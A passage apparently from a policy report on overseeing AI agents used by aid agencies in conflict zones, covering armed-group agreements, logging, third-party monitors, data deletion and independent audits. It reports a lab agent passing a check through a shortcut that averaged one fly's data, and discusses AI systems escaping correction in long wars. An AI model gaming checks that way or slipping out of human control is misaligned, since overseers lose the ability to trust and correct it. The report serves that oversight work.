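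No published evidence shows that the dispute over biometrics led to the arrests. The Houthis called the detainees spies without offering evidence, and they also held employees of charities and embassies who had nothing to do with WFP's register. But the agreement on registration did not protect the people who had to carry it out. An agency that brought an AI agent into such a place would be adding a foreign system that reads messages and stores locations, and the authorities would hold its local staff responsible. The agency should ask those staff whether they think the agent is worth the risk before it approaches the authorities.

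### Rules that an armed group signs

An armed group can't join a treaty, so Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, offers a substitute called a Deed of Commitment. The first deed, from 2000, bans anti-personnel mines. Later ones cover sexual violence, hunger, health care and the protection of children in war. A group that signs the mine ban promises to give its commanders the necessary orders, punish those who disobey and admit inspectors. It also accepts that Geneva Call may publish whether the group has complied. The deed states that signing does not affect the group's legal status, which partly answers the objection about recognition.

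Geneva Call reports that in 2025 it engaged with 186 armed groups and de facto authorities, trained more than 6,500 of their members and secured 15 new commitments. Many groups will evidently talk, but far fewer will sign a commitment in a given year. Those that sign often want to look like a responsible future government. They may also want to protect their own people, since mines kill their fighters and the families who support them.

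The model would suit some rules about AI agents better than others. A group's leaders could promise not to demand the names of applicants, not to detain auditors and not to close the cash shops in the week of a payment. Outsiders could check the last promise fairly easily, because the mobile-money company's records would show that withdrawals had stopped. A promise not to add invented households to the list would be much harder to verify. A commander would also lose money by keeping it, whereas a ban on mines protects his own men.

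The Houthis' written guarantees of 2019 show that a signature alone can mean little. Geneva Call's deeds add inspection and publicity. A deed covering AI agents would need both, along with a named commander for the agency to call when a checkpoint turns back an auditor. The recognised government might regard such a deed as an insult, so the agency could offer the government the same text to sign.

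### Governments that lend out their authority

A recognised government can also delegate part of its authority to outsiders. Guatemala did this in a 2006 agreement with the United Nations that created the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG). Its foreign and Guatemalan investigators built cases with the national prosecutor's office and brought them before Guatemalan courts. In 2015 their investigation of a customs fraud forced President Otto Pérez Molina to resign. CICIG and the attorney general later asked for the next president, Jimmy Morales, to lose his immunity over the financing of his campaign. Morales refused to renew the commission's mandate, and it closed in September 2019.

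The mission to the Solomon Islands lasted from 2003 to 2017. Parliament passed a law granting powers and legal immunity to the mission's police. In 2006 a new government barred the country's Australian police commissioner from returning, but it left the mission in place. The mission mainly restored order and supported the state's finances, which most politicians wanted, whereas CICIG prosecuted the people who could close it.

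*Weapons of the Weak State*, Campbell and Matanock's study of 35 UN missions between 2000 and 2020, explains why even a poor state keeps so much power over the outsiders it invites. No agreement can foresee everything, so somebody has to decide the points it leaves open, and on a sovereign state's territory that is usually the state. Its government can use ordinary procedures to influence what a mission may do, where it works, whom it hires and when it leaves. When the UN governs a territory itself, it settles the open points, but Campbell and Matanock note that it set up no new administrations of that kind after 2000.

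If a government wanted to create a similar commission for AI agents, the agreement would have to settle in advance the four matters that Campbell and Matanock identify. It should name the agents the commission can examine, including any that the police or the welfare ministry use, and the districts it can enter. The commission should choose its own staff, with visas agreed beforehand. Its term should extend beyond the signing president's time in office, and the agreement should say who keeps the records if the commission closes early. The commission would also need the power to copy a deployer's logs without asking a minister each time, money from outside the national budget, and a domestic partner who can go to court, as CICIG had in the national prosecutors.

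Such a commission could be far smaller than the Solomon Islands mission because it would run nothing itself. It would still have CICIG's problem. A government might happily let foreigners inspect aid organisations' AI agents, but it would have a motive to end the agreement if the inspectors started asking how the police used one. A commission that begins with welfare and credit might survive longer and build some public support before it reaches the police, though the people the police are targeting would have to wait.

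The government also can't delegate authority it doesn't have. In district A, the commission could enter an office on the state's authority. The government has no authority in B, so there the commission would need the consent of the armed group as well, and the group would see the commission as an arm of the government.

### Whether outside help weakens a government

Research on ordinary services gives little support to the common worry that people will think less of their state if outsiders do its work. With AI agents, the worry is that families who see foreigners investigating an agent's mistakes may conclude that their own officials are useless. Jennifer Brass, a political scientist who studied charities and local government in Kenya, found little sign that charities' services reduced people's regard for the state. Officials and charities often worked together, and people tended to give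 the government some credit for the results.

Experiments support this. In a national survey in Bangladesh, Simone Dietrich, Minhaj Mahmud and Matthew Winters told some respondents that the United States had paid for a health project. Those respondents had slightly more confidence in their local authorities than the others did, perhaps because they credited officials with attracting the money. An earlier experiment by Dietrich and Winters, about an American-funded HIV programme in India, also found little evidence of harm to the government's standing.

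In Colombia, a programme called ComunPaz tried to replace rebel rule by improving how state and village authorities settled disputes together. A field experiment in *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* (Blair, Moscoso and colleagues, 2022) found that the programme raised trust in some state institutions and apparently lowered trust in armed groups, but people did not take more of their disputes to either the state or the village authorities. An aid agency that set up a joint complaints office might likewise improve the government's reputation and still receive hardly any complaints.

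All these studies concern help that people wanted. An investigation that publishes an official's misuse of an agent could well lower trust in the government, and deservedly. The evidence also suggests that a commander in district B could gain standing by taking credit for the cash agent's payments, since De Bruin and colleagues found that people judge an armed group less harshly when it provides services. The agency could state in every payment message who is paying and that nobody local chose the recipients. This would cost almost nothing, but it might annoy a commander who read it.

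### Armed groups and security forces as deployers

An authority that could oversee AI agents may also deploy AI itself. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) collects evidence on how armed actors already use it. By 2025 Ukrainian army units were using software that lets one operator pick a target while a group of drones coordinates the strike. Nobody had yet observed swarms in combat that chose their own targets without human input. Terrorist groups' use of generative AI was still mostly experimental. People had used chatbots to plan several attacks and plots in 2025, but there was little evidence that this made them more effective.

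Drones have spread much faster than AI. Criminal cartels in Mexico carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukraine reportedly sent about 20 experienced operators and 150 drones to the Syrian rebel group HTS, which had been making its own drones since 2019. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not AI, has moved between conflicts so far. Most of this evidence is about weapons and propaganda, so it is little help in judging whether an armed group has used an AI agent to tax people or screen them at checkpoints. Those uses would be harder to observe than an attack.

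State security forces are a more immediate concern, because they have budgets, databases and legal access to phone records. The Global Center on AI Governance has documented that some governments already misuse AI. When a police force buys an agent, there is usually a contract, an invoice and a supplier. A foreign supplier that hosts the model can close the account, and its home government can restrict the export.

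The UN Security Council appoints panels of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions. They photograph wreckage, read serial numbers and ask manufacturers who bought the parts. In 2021 the panel on Libya identified a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel's report did not establish whether any drone had picked its own target. Doing so would have required the drone's software and records, which investigators can seldom recover from wreckage.

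An open-weight model is even harder to trace, because a copied file has no serial number that leads to a buyer. Investigators might find the computers, the cloud account used to rent them, or a defector who describes the system. If an armed group runs such a model on its own machines and refuses all contact, nobody outside the group can monitor it, audit it or switch it off. Outsiders can only document the harm for a later court or sanctions list, restrict the hardware, and keep the group from getting the data it would need. For an aid agency in district B, protecting data is the most practical of these, which is a reason to collect less about each family.

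### Long wars and the handing over of authority

Kempkey and colleagues also argue that long conflicts may encourage people to give AI systems too much authority. War takes away staff, money and political attention, especially in fragile states. AI systems could fill the resulting gaps in administration, intelligence and coordination. They would then gain information, the power to act and freedom from human approval, while fewer officials would remain to correct them. If such a system had goals its users did not intend, it could do more damage before anyone noticed.

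They add that anyone trying to intervene would then face three problems. Observers might lack reliable information from inside the conflict zone. They might be unable to tell that an AI system had caused the harm. Even if they could, perhaps no one would have the undisputed jurisdiction, physical access or security to inspect the system or shut it down. District C has all three problems.

The paper describes this as its most speculative part and deliberately gives no numerical estimates. The argument assumes that the warring parties obtain very capable systems, and that safety requires giving up some speed or performance. Commanders might instead become more cautious, since an unpredictable weapon can lose a war. AI might also strengthen a weak administration by keeping better records and reducing corruption, provided it assists officials rather than replacing them. Satellite images and other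 public data could make conflict zones easier to observe.

The claim about vanishing staff needs fewer of these assumptions than the claim about hidden goals, and it applies to aid agencies as well as armies. When WFP ended its last 365 contracts in northern Yemen, it lost the people who knew the districts. An agency in that position could still receive text messages and, if the phone company cooperated, send money. It would be under great pressure to let an AI agent decide who gets the money. Using the agent might even be the right choice, because the alternative could be no aid at all, but the agent would take over just as the agency lost the last people who could tell a false application from a true one.

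Long wars may also give some armed groups more reason to make and keep rules, an effect that Kempkey and colleagues do not discuss. By Arjona's reasoning, a group that expects to hold a district for years has more reason to do so than one that may lose it next month. An agency may therefore be more likely to reach a lasting agreement with the most entrenched groups, although the Houthis had ruled Sanaa for more than a decade when they raided the UN's offices in 2025.

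An agency can guard against gradually losing control by making each of the agent's powers depend on a particular person. In the cash example, the agency might let the agent end a household's payments only while someone who knows the district is available to reverse the decision. If that person flees or the authorities in district B arrest them, the agent loses that power and keeps paying everyone on the existing list until the agency finds a replacement.

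## Monitoring what an agent does

Someone with authority to reverse an agent's decisions also needs a way to learn what it decided. Suppose the cash agent, during its monthly recheck, reads a grandmother's birth year as 1981 instead of 1951. Her household in district B no longer counts as headed by an older person, so the agent drops it. To catch the mistake, a monitor would need a record with five parts, and no organisation holds all of them.

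| Part of the record | What it contains in this case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The criteria and the agent's instructions on that day, and the model version | The agency, with the provider for the model |
| Data consulted | The family's messages, the registration entry, and the birth year as the agent read it | The agency, with copies at the text-message firm and the cloud company |
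| Action | The refusal and the text message announcing it | The agency, with the text-message firm for delivery |
| Authorisation | The rule or person that allowed the refusal, and what that person saw | The agency |
| Outcome | Whether the message or money reached the family, and what happened next | The mobile-money company for withdrawals, and the family for everything else |

The authorisation entry is easy to get wrong. Penda Health's software, for example, did not at first record whether clinicians had seen its red alerts. In the cash programme, a log that named the finance officer as the approver of each decision would be false, because the officer checks only the total. It would also leave the officer to be blamed for a refusal that no person had examined.

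### Identifiers, logs and what the provider can see

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three ways to make agents easier to track: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. It resembles the watermark that some companies put in AI-generated images, but it also covers actions an agent takes through other software, such as sending a payment. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) adds that identifiers should indicate which developer is accountable.

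In the cash programme, the mobile-money company would need an identifier on each batch of payments to know that an agent had compiled it. Each text message to a family could include a notice that software had made the decision and a number to call.

Some companies already use identifiers on the web. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has cryptographically signed its requests to websites since 2025, so a website can check that a visitor is that agent. A text message has no comparable signature, and a fraudster could copy the agency's line word for word. Identifiers also depend on the operator's cooperation, since a lender that wanted to hide its loan agent would leave them out.

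Activity logs can be very detailed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can make agents record their own work automatically, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to follow than a human employee's. But it also warns that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for the usual ways of monitoring. Chan and colleagues describe versions of each measure that differ in how much they reveal and how intrusive they are. In the grandmother's case, a light log might hold a date, a household number and the reason "age criterion not met". A monitor could use that to count refusals by reason, but would also need the birth year to see the error.

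The provider of a hosted model can also look for misuse across all its customers. Typically, automated classifiers scan requests for signs of fraud, malicious software or weapons work, and staff examine the flagged accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on operations they have found this way. Such monitoring might catch someone who used the agency's account to pick out families from one ethnic group. It would probably miss the grandmother's refusal, which looks like ordinary office work.

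The provider's copy of the evidence may not last long either. By default, OpenAI has kept requests from businesses that build on its models for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and some approved customers can opt out. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) lists ways to protect users' privacy, including not recording requests, switching off audit classifiers and deleting logs after a time. Each also removes something a monitor could have used. But keeping everything is risky too, since a provider that served hundreds of aid agencies and stored every request might know more about displaced people than any government does.

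### What disappears before it reaches the monitor

When an agent runs on an open-weight model, the model's provider cannot monitor it. The deployer can still keep a full log, but outsiders have no second copy to check it against, and a deployer that misuses the agent can edit the log or never start one.

Even a log that no one has tampered with can mislead when families share phones. Suppose three families in district B use one phone. Under a limit of one payment per phone number each month, the mobile-money company would pay the first family and reject the other two, and the log would record two prevented duplicates. The agency could avoid this by giving each household its own ID number in the database and letting several households register the same phone, but that rule would also help fraudsters.

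A network fault can make it look as if a family chose not to reply. If the agent asks for a missing birth date and a poor connection delays the answer by four days, the log may show only that the family did not reply. In district C, a nine-day network failure would produce nine days without refusals or complaints, which could look like an improvement. The agency should ask the phone company for outage dates and mark them in the log.

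A monitor may also be unable to read what families wrote. If staff in the capital translate the conversations with the same AI model the agent runs on, the translation may well repeat the agent's misunderstanding of a dialect word, and the record would look consistent. It would be safer to pay someone who speaks the language and has no ties to either side in the conflict to read 50 randomly chosen conversations a month. This would show whether the agent generally understands people, though it would not find every error.

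### Why people struggle to supervise agents

Supervision is difficult even with a complete and readable log. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) examined what supervision involves. They interviewed people who build and use agents, and did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. The scientists set repeatable tasks, ran the agents under fixed conditions and then examined the results, logs and failures, rather than watching the agents continuously.

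In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it in effect used one fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

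An eligibility agent could fail in the same way. If it treated the first application from a village as typical and judged the neighbours by it, the village's approval rate might look about right while the agent refused some of its poorest families. A monitor who checked only totals would miss this, but checking individual decisions takes much longer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. If the cash agent's logs were that long, reading a monthly sample of 400 decisions would take 200 hours, ten times as long as at three minutes each. The agency should therefore decide what a reviewer needs to see and have the software put that on one page.

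Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor shortcut. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. In the grandmother's case, the agent might explain coherently that the applicant was too young. To check that, the reviewer needs to see the birth year the agent used next to the original entry.

Watching an agent while it works adds time pressure, so the lead scientist in the laboratory looked for a few telling signs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if two lines on a graph did not alternate, something had gone wrong earlier. A monitor of the cash agent could similarly plot applications and refusals by village and language each week. If a village suddenly stopped applying, or a language had twice the usual refusal rate, that would be a reason to phone. But such signs miss small errors. In the fly task, two programming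 languages counted from different starting numbers, which could shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looked plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see its actions, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They found that developers tend to provide ways to intervene, often a pause button or a request for approval, but neglect to show supervisors what the agent can do and what it is doing. They also argue that a reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting mistakes.

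The fieldwork vignettes come from one laboratory, so they show how supervision fails but not how often. The scientists were also unusually well placed to notice errors, because they understood the agents and had designed tasks for which they knew a good method. An aid worker reviewing a refusal in district B may have neither advantage, and may also have a slow connection and hundreds of other files, so supervision there is probably harder than in the laboratory.

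### What a log cannot show

Even a perfect log and complete payment records would leave the most important facts uncertain, including who kept the money. The log can show that the agent sent a payment instruction, and the mobile-money company can confirm that the money reached an account and that someone withdrew it. But the phone's owner might be a cousin who passes on half, a shopkeeper might charge an unofficial fee, or a commander's men might be waiting outside the shop to take the money. All the electronic records would match even though the family was still hungry.

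Eligibility has the same problem. The log contains what an applicant wrote and what the database held, and the agent can apply the criteria correctly to false information. The 500 invented households in the earlier example would produce 500 records with no visible errors. A family that left district B in March may still be receiving money there in June because no one has updated the database.

To settle either question, somebody has to ask people outside the system, preferably where they live.

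### Sending someone to look

Aid agencies faced this problem long before they had AI agents. When staff could no longer travel safely, agencies ran programmes from another city or country through local partners and paid third-party monitors to check that the work had happened. *The use of third-party monitoring in insecure contexts* (Sagmeister, Steets and colleagues, 2016) examines the practice in Afghanistan, Somalia and Syria. It draws on 59 interviews with aid agencies, monitoring firms and donors who worked either in Afghanistan or, from Turkey, on Syria. Its account of Somalia relies mainly on documents.

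Most agencies in Afghanistan rated the credibility of their monitors' data between 5 and 7 out of 10, even allowing for the country's low standards of data collection. Agencies working on Syria gave an average of 7. Almost all agencies reported frequent irregularities, including data from places the monitors had never visited.

Laziness is only one reason monitoring can be unreliable. Firms win contracts by claiming they can reach dangerous areas, so they exaggerate their access. One interviewee said that firms agreed to every project and never said one was too dangerous. The monitors with the best access often belong to the local networks they report on, and there were signs that those with closer ties said less about corruption. Repeated visits can also bias monitors, as a charity in Syria found when its own monitors grew closer to the bakery owners who received its flour. Translation between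 English and Arabic, or between Arabic dialects, also introduced errors.

Fear can keep monitors from reporting what they find. *Data sharing and third-party monitoring in humanitarian response* (Diepeveen, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) draws on 40 interviews about Somalia, none of them with aid recipients. It describes an interviewer for a monitoring firm who was afraid to report that local leaders were siphoning off cash transfers. The programme's logs would have recorded those payments as complete, and so would a survey by someone equally frightened. The paper also cites an earlier account of a Somali monitor whom the charity under review warned of violent reprisal if evidence of its fraud became public.

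Subcontracting makes such gaps harder to notice. In Somalia, a donor may hire an international firm, which hires a Somali firm, which hires interviewers for a few days. Many interviewers did not know what happened to their data, and donors were often unsure under what conditions it had been collected. The data may also look more certain in a polished report with maps than in an interviewer's notebook. *Outsourcing accountability*, a later article based on 60 interviews in Somalia, found that donors were well aware of accountability problems in the aid sector but less critical of the monitors' own data.

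Third-party monitors can still be worth having. A donor representative told Sagmeister and colleagues that monitors had reduced fraud in the Somalia response. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Third Party Monitoring in Volatile Environments* argues that lenders and donors could not justify paying for work in conflict zones without some such checks. Its examples mainly concern the quality of infrastructure, however, and a photograph is much better evidence that a bridge is finished than that a family is poor. Monitors of a cash programme would have to rely more on what people tell them.

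Sagmeister and colleagues report estimates of $2,000 to $4,000 for one monitoring visit in Afghanistan. At $3,000 each, visiting 20 villages a quarter would cost the cash programme $60,000, less than 1 percent of the $7.2 million it pays out each quarter. The agency could afford both these visits and checks on the monitors. The few agencies that tracked field teams by GPS had more confidence in the results. WFP's managers in Afghanistan made random checks that monitors had visited their sites. Neither method can show whether people answered honestly. Carrying location-stamped photographs on a phone could also get a monitor arrested at a checkpoint.

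Hiring local people also passes the danger on to them. All but one of the monitoring firms that Sagmeister and colleagues interviewed had experienced a killing, a kidnapping or serious threats of either, yet only one commissioning agency took responsibility for the monitors' security. A woman working in Somalia told Diepeveen and colleagues that her firm allowed her to refuse dangerous assignments, but she did not dare, because it might not hire her again. An agency that sends monitors into district B because it considers the district too dangerous for its own staff should at least pay for the monitors' insurance, share its security information with them and keep offering work to those who turn down a trip.

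### Two experiments in Udaipur

Good information changes little unless someone acts on it. Two experiments in Udaipur, a poor rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, show this well because the same charity, Seva Mandir, monitored attendance in both.

The first concerned Seva Mandir's own village schools, each with a single teacher, where teachers were absent 44 percent of the time. In 2003 the charity randomly chose 60 of 120 schools to receive a camera (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan 2011, *Incentives Work*). After some closures, 57 schools with cameras and 56 comparison schools remained. A pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time. A day counted if the photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

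Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' attendance and 50 more for each further day, so 20 days brought 1,000 rupees. Teachers in the comparison schools received 1,000 whatever their attendance, though the charity could in principle dismiss them. Researchers made one unannounced visit a month to every school. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21 percent of the time and the others 42 percent. After a year, pupils in the camera schools also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests, a modest gain. Four years after the start, attendance was still 72 percent with cameras and 61 percent without.

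The bonus seems to have mattered more than the camera. The camera was there all month for every teacher, but those who had missed too many days to earn that month's bonus came less often, and their attendance jumped when the new month began. Teachers who were already earning the bonus showed no such jump.

The second experiment monitored government nurses. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) reports that an earlier survey had found small health centres closed 56 percent of the time. From early 2006, nurses in randomly chosen centres had to stamp a register three times on each monitored day, using a machine that printed the time. Seva Mandir collected the registers. If a nurse was absent for more than half the monitored days in a month, the district health administration was to dock her pay for her absences, and suspend her after a second such month.

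Of the centres with one nurse, 33 had monitoring on Mondays and 39 served for comparison. In unannounced visits between May and October 2006, the nurse was present on 59 percent of Mondays in the monitored centres and 30 percent in the others. The size of this early gain is uncertain because visits to the comparison centres began only in September. From November to the following June, the nurse was present on 43 percent of Mondays in both groups. In a second part of the study, 16 centres had monitoring for an additional nurse on a yearly contract. The improvement lasted longer, but it too had almost disappeared by the end.

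The official records showed no rise in absences, because nurses reported more and more "exempt days" for surveys or immunisation work in the villages, where nobody could check on them. Their supervisors were supposed to verify these days but approved them or let them pass. Official meetings had not increased, and the supervisors would not share their own lists with the researchers. More of the stamping machines also stopped working, and some looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. The penalties officially remained in place, but hardly any nurse received one in the later months.

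The experiments cannot isolate one cause because they differed in several respects. Seva Mandir employed the teachers, while the nurses worked for the state. Teachers with cameras could earn more, whereas the nurses faced only penalties. Insecure contracts probably made the teachers easier to discipline, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the additional nurses also had yearly contracts and their improvement still faded. The most convincing explanation is who controlled whether attendance records had consequences. Seva Mandir wanted teachers in school and calculated their pay from the photographs. The health officials had not asked for the nurses' scheme, faced the nurses' complaints about it, and could excuse any absence. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research centre that ran the study, concludes that supervisors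 quickly undermine incentives if they have any discretion over applying them.

Applying this lesson to AI agents is an inference. Suppose a reviewer samples 400 of the cash agent's refusals and thinks that 40 are wrong. If the programme manager can relabel 35 of them as connection faults or late documents, the reported error rate falls from 10 percent to just over 1 percent without anyone having to fix anything. The agency could agree with its funder beforehand that if the error rate exceeds 5 percent, the agent loses the power to end payments until staff have found the cause. The manager could explain individual cases but not remove them from the count, and each report would include the number of excuses.

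Some discretion should remain. Seva Mandir guaranteed its teachers 500 rupees a month, however few days they worked, for ethical and political reasons. Staff should similarly be free to pay a family that the rules would exclude, but not to excuse the agent's mistakes. Researchers in both experiments also made unannounced visits to see what was really happening. They found valid photographs for a closed school in 7 percent of the cases they could compare, mostly because the teacher had left in the middle of the day. The cash agency needs a similar second source of information even if its log seems sound.

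### When the record itself is dangerous

A fuller record is more useful to someone who wants to find the people in it. Since 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh have jointly registered Rohingya refugees who fled Myanmar. The refugees received a "Smart Card" that they needed to get aid. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), Bangladesh submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar between 2018 and 2021, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could assess who might return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but confirmed that those from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration.

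Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees. Only one said staff had asked him about sharing data with Myanmar, and he felt unable to refuse because he needed the card. Another found a box on his printed receipt ticked "yes", although nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one later learned that they were on lists of people Myanmar had verified for return, and all 21 hid in other camps. By then, Bangladesh had not forced any of the refugees in the camps to return.

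UNHCR denied wrongdoing, saying it had explained the purposes, obtained consent and put no one at risk. Twenty-four people are too few to show how often staff asked the question properly. But under UNHCR's own guidelines, it should not share individual case information with the country of origin, and its staff acknowledged that they had not discussed specific risks with refugees before registering them. Zara Rahman, a researcher who had warned about the registration in 2017, writes in *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done* that biometric data, once shared, is virtually impossible to get rid of.

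When the Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021, they took over digital identity and payroll systems and the data already in them. Input's *Taliban utilizes leftover biometric data to monitor Afghans* quotes Human Rights Watch's finding that foreign governments, UN agencies and the World Bank had funded or helped build such systems. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* reports that the systems contain iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives. It also suggests that the Taliban may already have used the data in some cases.

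Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear*, covering the same research, says it is uncertain how much the Taliban could actually search. According to Privacy International's *Afghanistan*, local journalists reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters had stopped buses and used biometric scanners to find and execute members of the security forces. Nobody has established where that data came from. Despite this uncertainty, tens of thousands of people were still in hiding a year after the takeover, afraid that the Taliban could track them through these systems, according to Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data*.

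Removing names from records does not always protect the people in them. Diepeveen and colleagues describe how someone could identify members of a religious group by combining the times and places of cash withdrawals with the locations of places of worship. The cash agent's payment records would be well suited to this kind of matching.

### What to record, where to keep it and when to delete it

These cases suggest that the agency should start by collecting less. The cash agent needs the applicant's birth year, the size of the household and a way to pay it. It does not need iris scans, occupations or the names of relatives elsewhere. Nobody can seize data that the agency never collected, but data it promises to guard is safe only if every future government keeps that promise and funds the protection.

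The agency should also store names and decisions separately. The log could identify each family by a random household number, while a second file links those numbers to names and phone numbers. The household numbers should not come from a formula applied to the phone number, because anyone who learned the formula could run every possible phone number through it and find the matches. A reviewer would normally see only the log. If soldiers took a laptop from the local partner, they would find decisions about numbered households but no names or phone numbers.

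The file of names should be kept out of reach of whoever is most likely to misuse it. For district B, that rules out both the armed group's territory and a ministry server in the capital. If the file is stored abroad, a foreign court could demand it, and local staff could lose access when the connection fails. The authorities may also insist that the data stay in the country, as under the compromise in Yemen. In that case the agency could encrypt the data and hold the key elsewhere, though soldiers might then threaten local staff to get the key. It would be safer if no one in the district could unlock the file and everyone knew that.

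Sharing data needs stricter rules than storing it. UNHCR gave data to Bangladesh, and Bangladesh passed it to Myanmar. The cash agency should therefore share only what it would be willing to let the worst plausible recipient have. It should ask for consent to each kind of sharing in the family's own language, and still pay families who refuse. Every monitoring contract should bind subcontractors to the same rules, because Diepeveen and colleagues found that local firms sometimes sent data through unencrypted channels and that a funder's request for data could override plans to delete it.

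Deletion is harder, because an audit next year may need what is dangerous to keep today. For the cash agent, a schedule might look like this:

| Record | Keep for | What a later auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Families' messages | 60 days after the decision | The chance to see whether the agent misunderstood them |
| Decisions by household number, with reasons and the facts used | One year | The chance to retest older cases |
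| The file linking numbers to names | While the family is in the programme, plus 60 days | The chance to find and interview former recipients and families the agent turned away |
| Totals by district and reason, and the criteria and instructions | Permanently | Nothing |

If the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs came to apply to the agency, it could conflict with the first line. However, the AI Act lets other laws, particularly data protection laws, set a different period.

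The agency can preserve some of the evidence by having cases checked before it deletes the messages. Each month an outside reviewer could examine 400 random decisions with the full messages and record the findings without names. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If an error affects 40 of the 40,000 households each month, a sample of 400 has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. Six monthly samples would raise that to about nine in ten, but by then the agency would have deleted the earliest messages and could no longer identify everyone the error had affected.

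An agency can also use privacy as an excuse to hide its failings. Some of the aid organisations that Diepeveen and colleagues interviewed worried that sharing more detailed data would expose their programmes' shortcomings to funders. Deleting a log to protect a family from a militia may also protect a manager from an auditor. The agency should set the deletion schedule before the programme starts, and stop deleting records of any case that draws a complaint, and of similar cases if the complaint suggests a wider fault. An outside body should hold those files so that the agency cannot lose them.

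How long the agency should keep records depends on whom the families have most reason to fear. If the main danger is a careless agency, keeping records longer makes sense. If the armed group in district B has begun arresting people who receive foreign money, the agency should delete messages within days and destroy the file of names if it can no longer protect it. It could still pay families whose phone numbers the mobile-money company holds, but some wrongful refusals would never be discovered. The company would also keep its own list of recipients, which the agency cannot delete.

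## Auditing an agent independently

The cash agency's deletion schedule gives an auditor only 60 days to identify a family that the agent has dropped from the programme. Auditors therefore need their rules, staff and permissions in place before the agent makes the decisions they will examine.

### From setting the standard to checking again

No single organisation is well placed to do the whole audit in the cash example, but several could share it.

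| Step | Who could do it | What could compromise them |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the standard | The foreign ministry and the agency, after asking families and local organisations | The agency may define errors narrowly, and the ministry may leave out whatever would embarrass it |
| Obtain access | The audit office of the ministry's own country, using the terms of the grant | It may protect its own government, and it has no power over a provider elsewhere |
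| Draw the cases | A university | It may depend on the agency for data or for permission to publish |
| Check them against the world | A local organisation or third-party monitors | Fear of the commander, relatives on the list, or income from the agency |
| Report | The university and the audit office | Either may soften a finding to keep the agency's cooperation |
| Check again | A second local team that did not make the first visits | It may share its findings with the first team beforehand |

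Error has to be defined before anyone sees the results, because people who already know the results can choose a definition that suits them. The grandmother whose birth year the agent misread is an easy case. A family whose registration entry was already wrong is harder to classify, because the agent applied the criteria correctly but the family still received nothing. The auditor should count both cases as errors and report their causes separately. Otherwise, the agency could lower its error rate by ignoring mistakes in its own database.

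Funders can also limit what an audit covers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a hiring service run by Barcelona Activa, a city agency whose staff use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists. The audit identified privacy and governance as possible problems, but its funding conditions restricted it to bias and fairness.

The Barcelona auditor's other difficulty was access. The auditor had about 497,000 records from five years, but TalentClue's methods for matching and ranking candidates were secret even from the agency that used them. The records also did not show whom each search had left out. For the cash agent, the ministry's grant agreement could give the auditor the full record of each decision, interviews with staff and permission to submit test applications. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that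 the US Government Accountability Office and inspectors general examine federal agencies' AI systems from outside. A similar office in the ministry's country could probably extend its audit to the aid agency, which receives the grant money, but it could not compel a model provider in a third country to cooperate.

The auditor should draw cases at random from everyone who applied, including people still waiting for a decision. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a test of AI agents on public-service tasks, found that the main failures were work the agents left undone and documents that contradicted the records. If the cash agent reads a family's application and does nothing, the family never gets a refusal, so a sample of refusals would not include them.

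People who never reached the agent do not appear among the applicants either. Galdón-Clavell found such a group by comparing the agency's records with a labour-force survey. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's workforce, but none appeared in the records. The cash auditor could ask a local organisation to list every household in a few villages and compare that list with the applications.

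Even a complete log shows only how the agent handled the situations it met. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that logs that seem comprehensive may not be enough for an accurate audit. For example, if no household headed by a child has applied yet, the auditor can submit an invented application from one, provided the agency blocks any payment.

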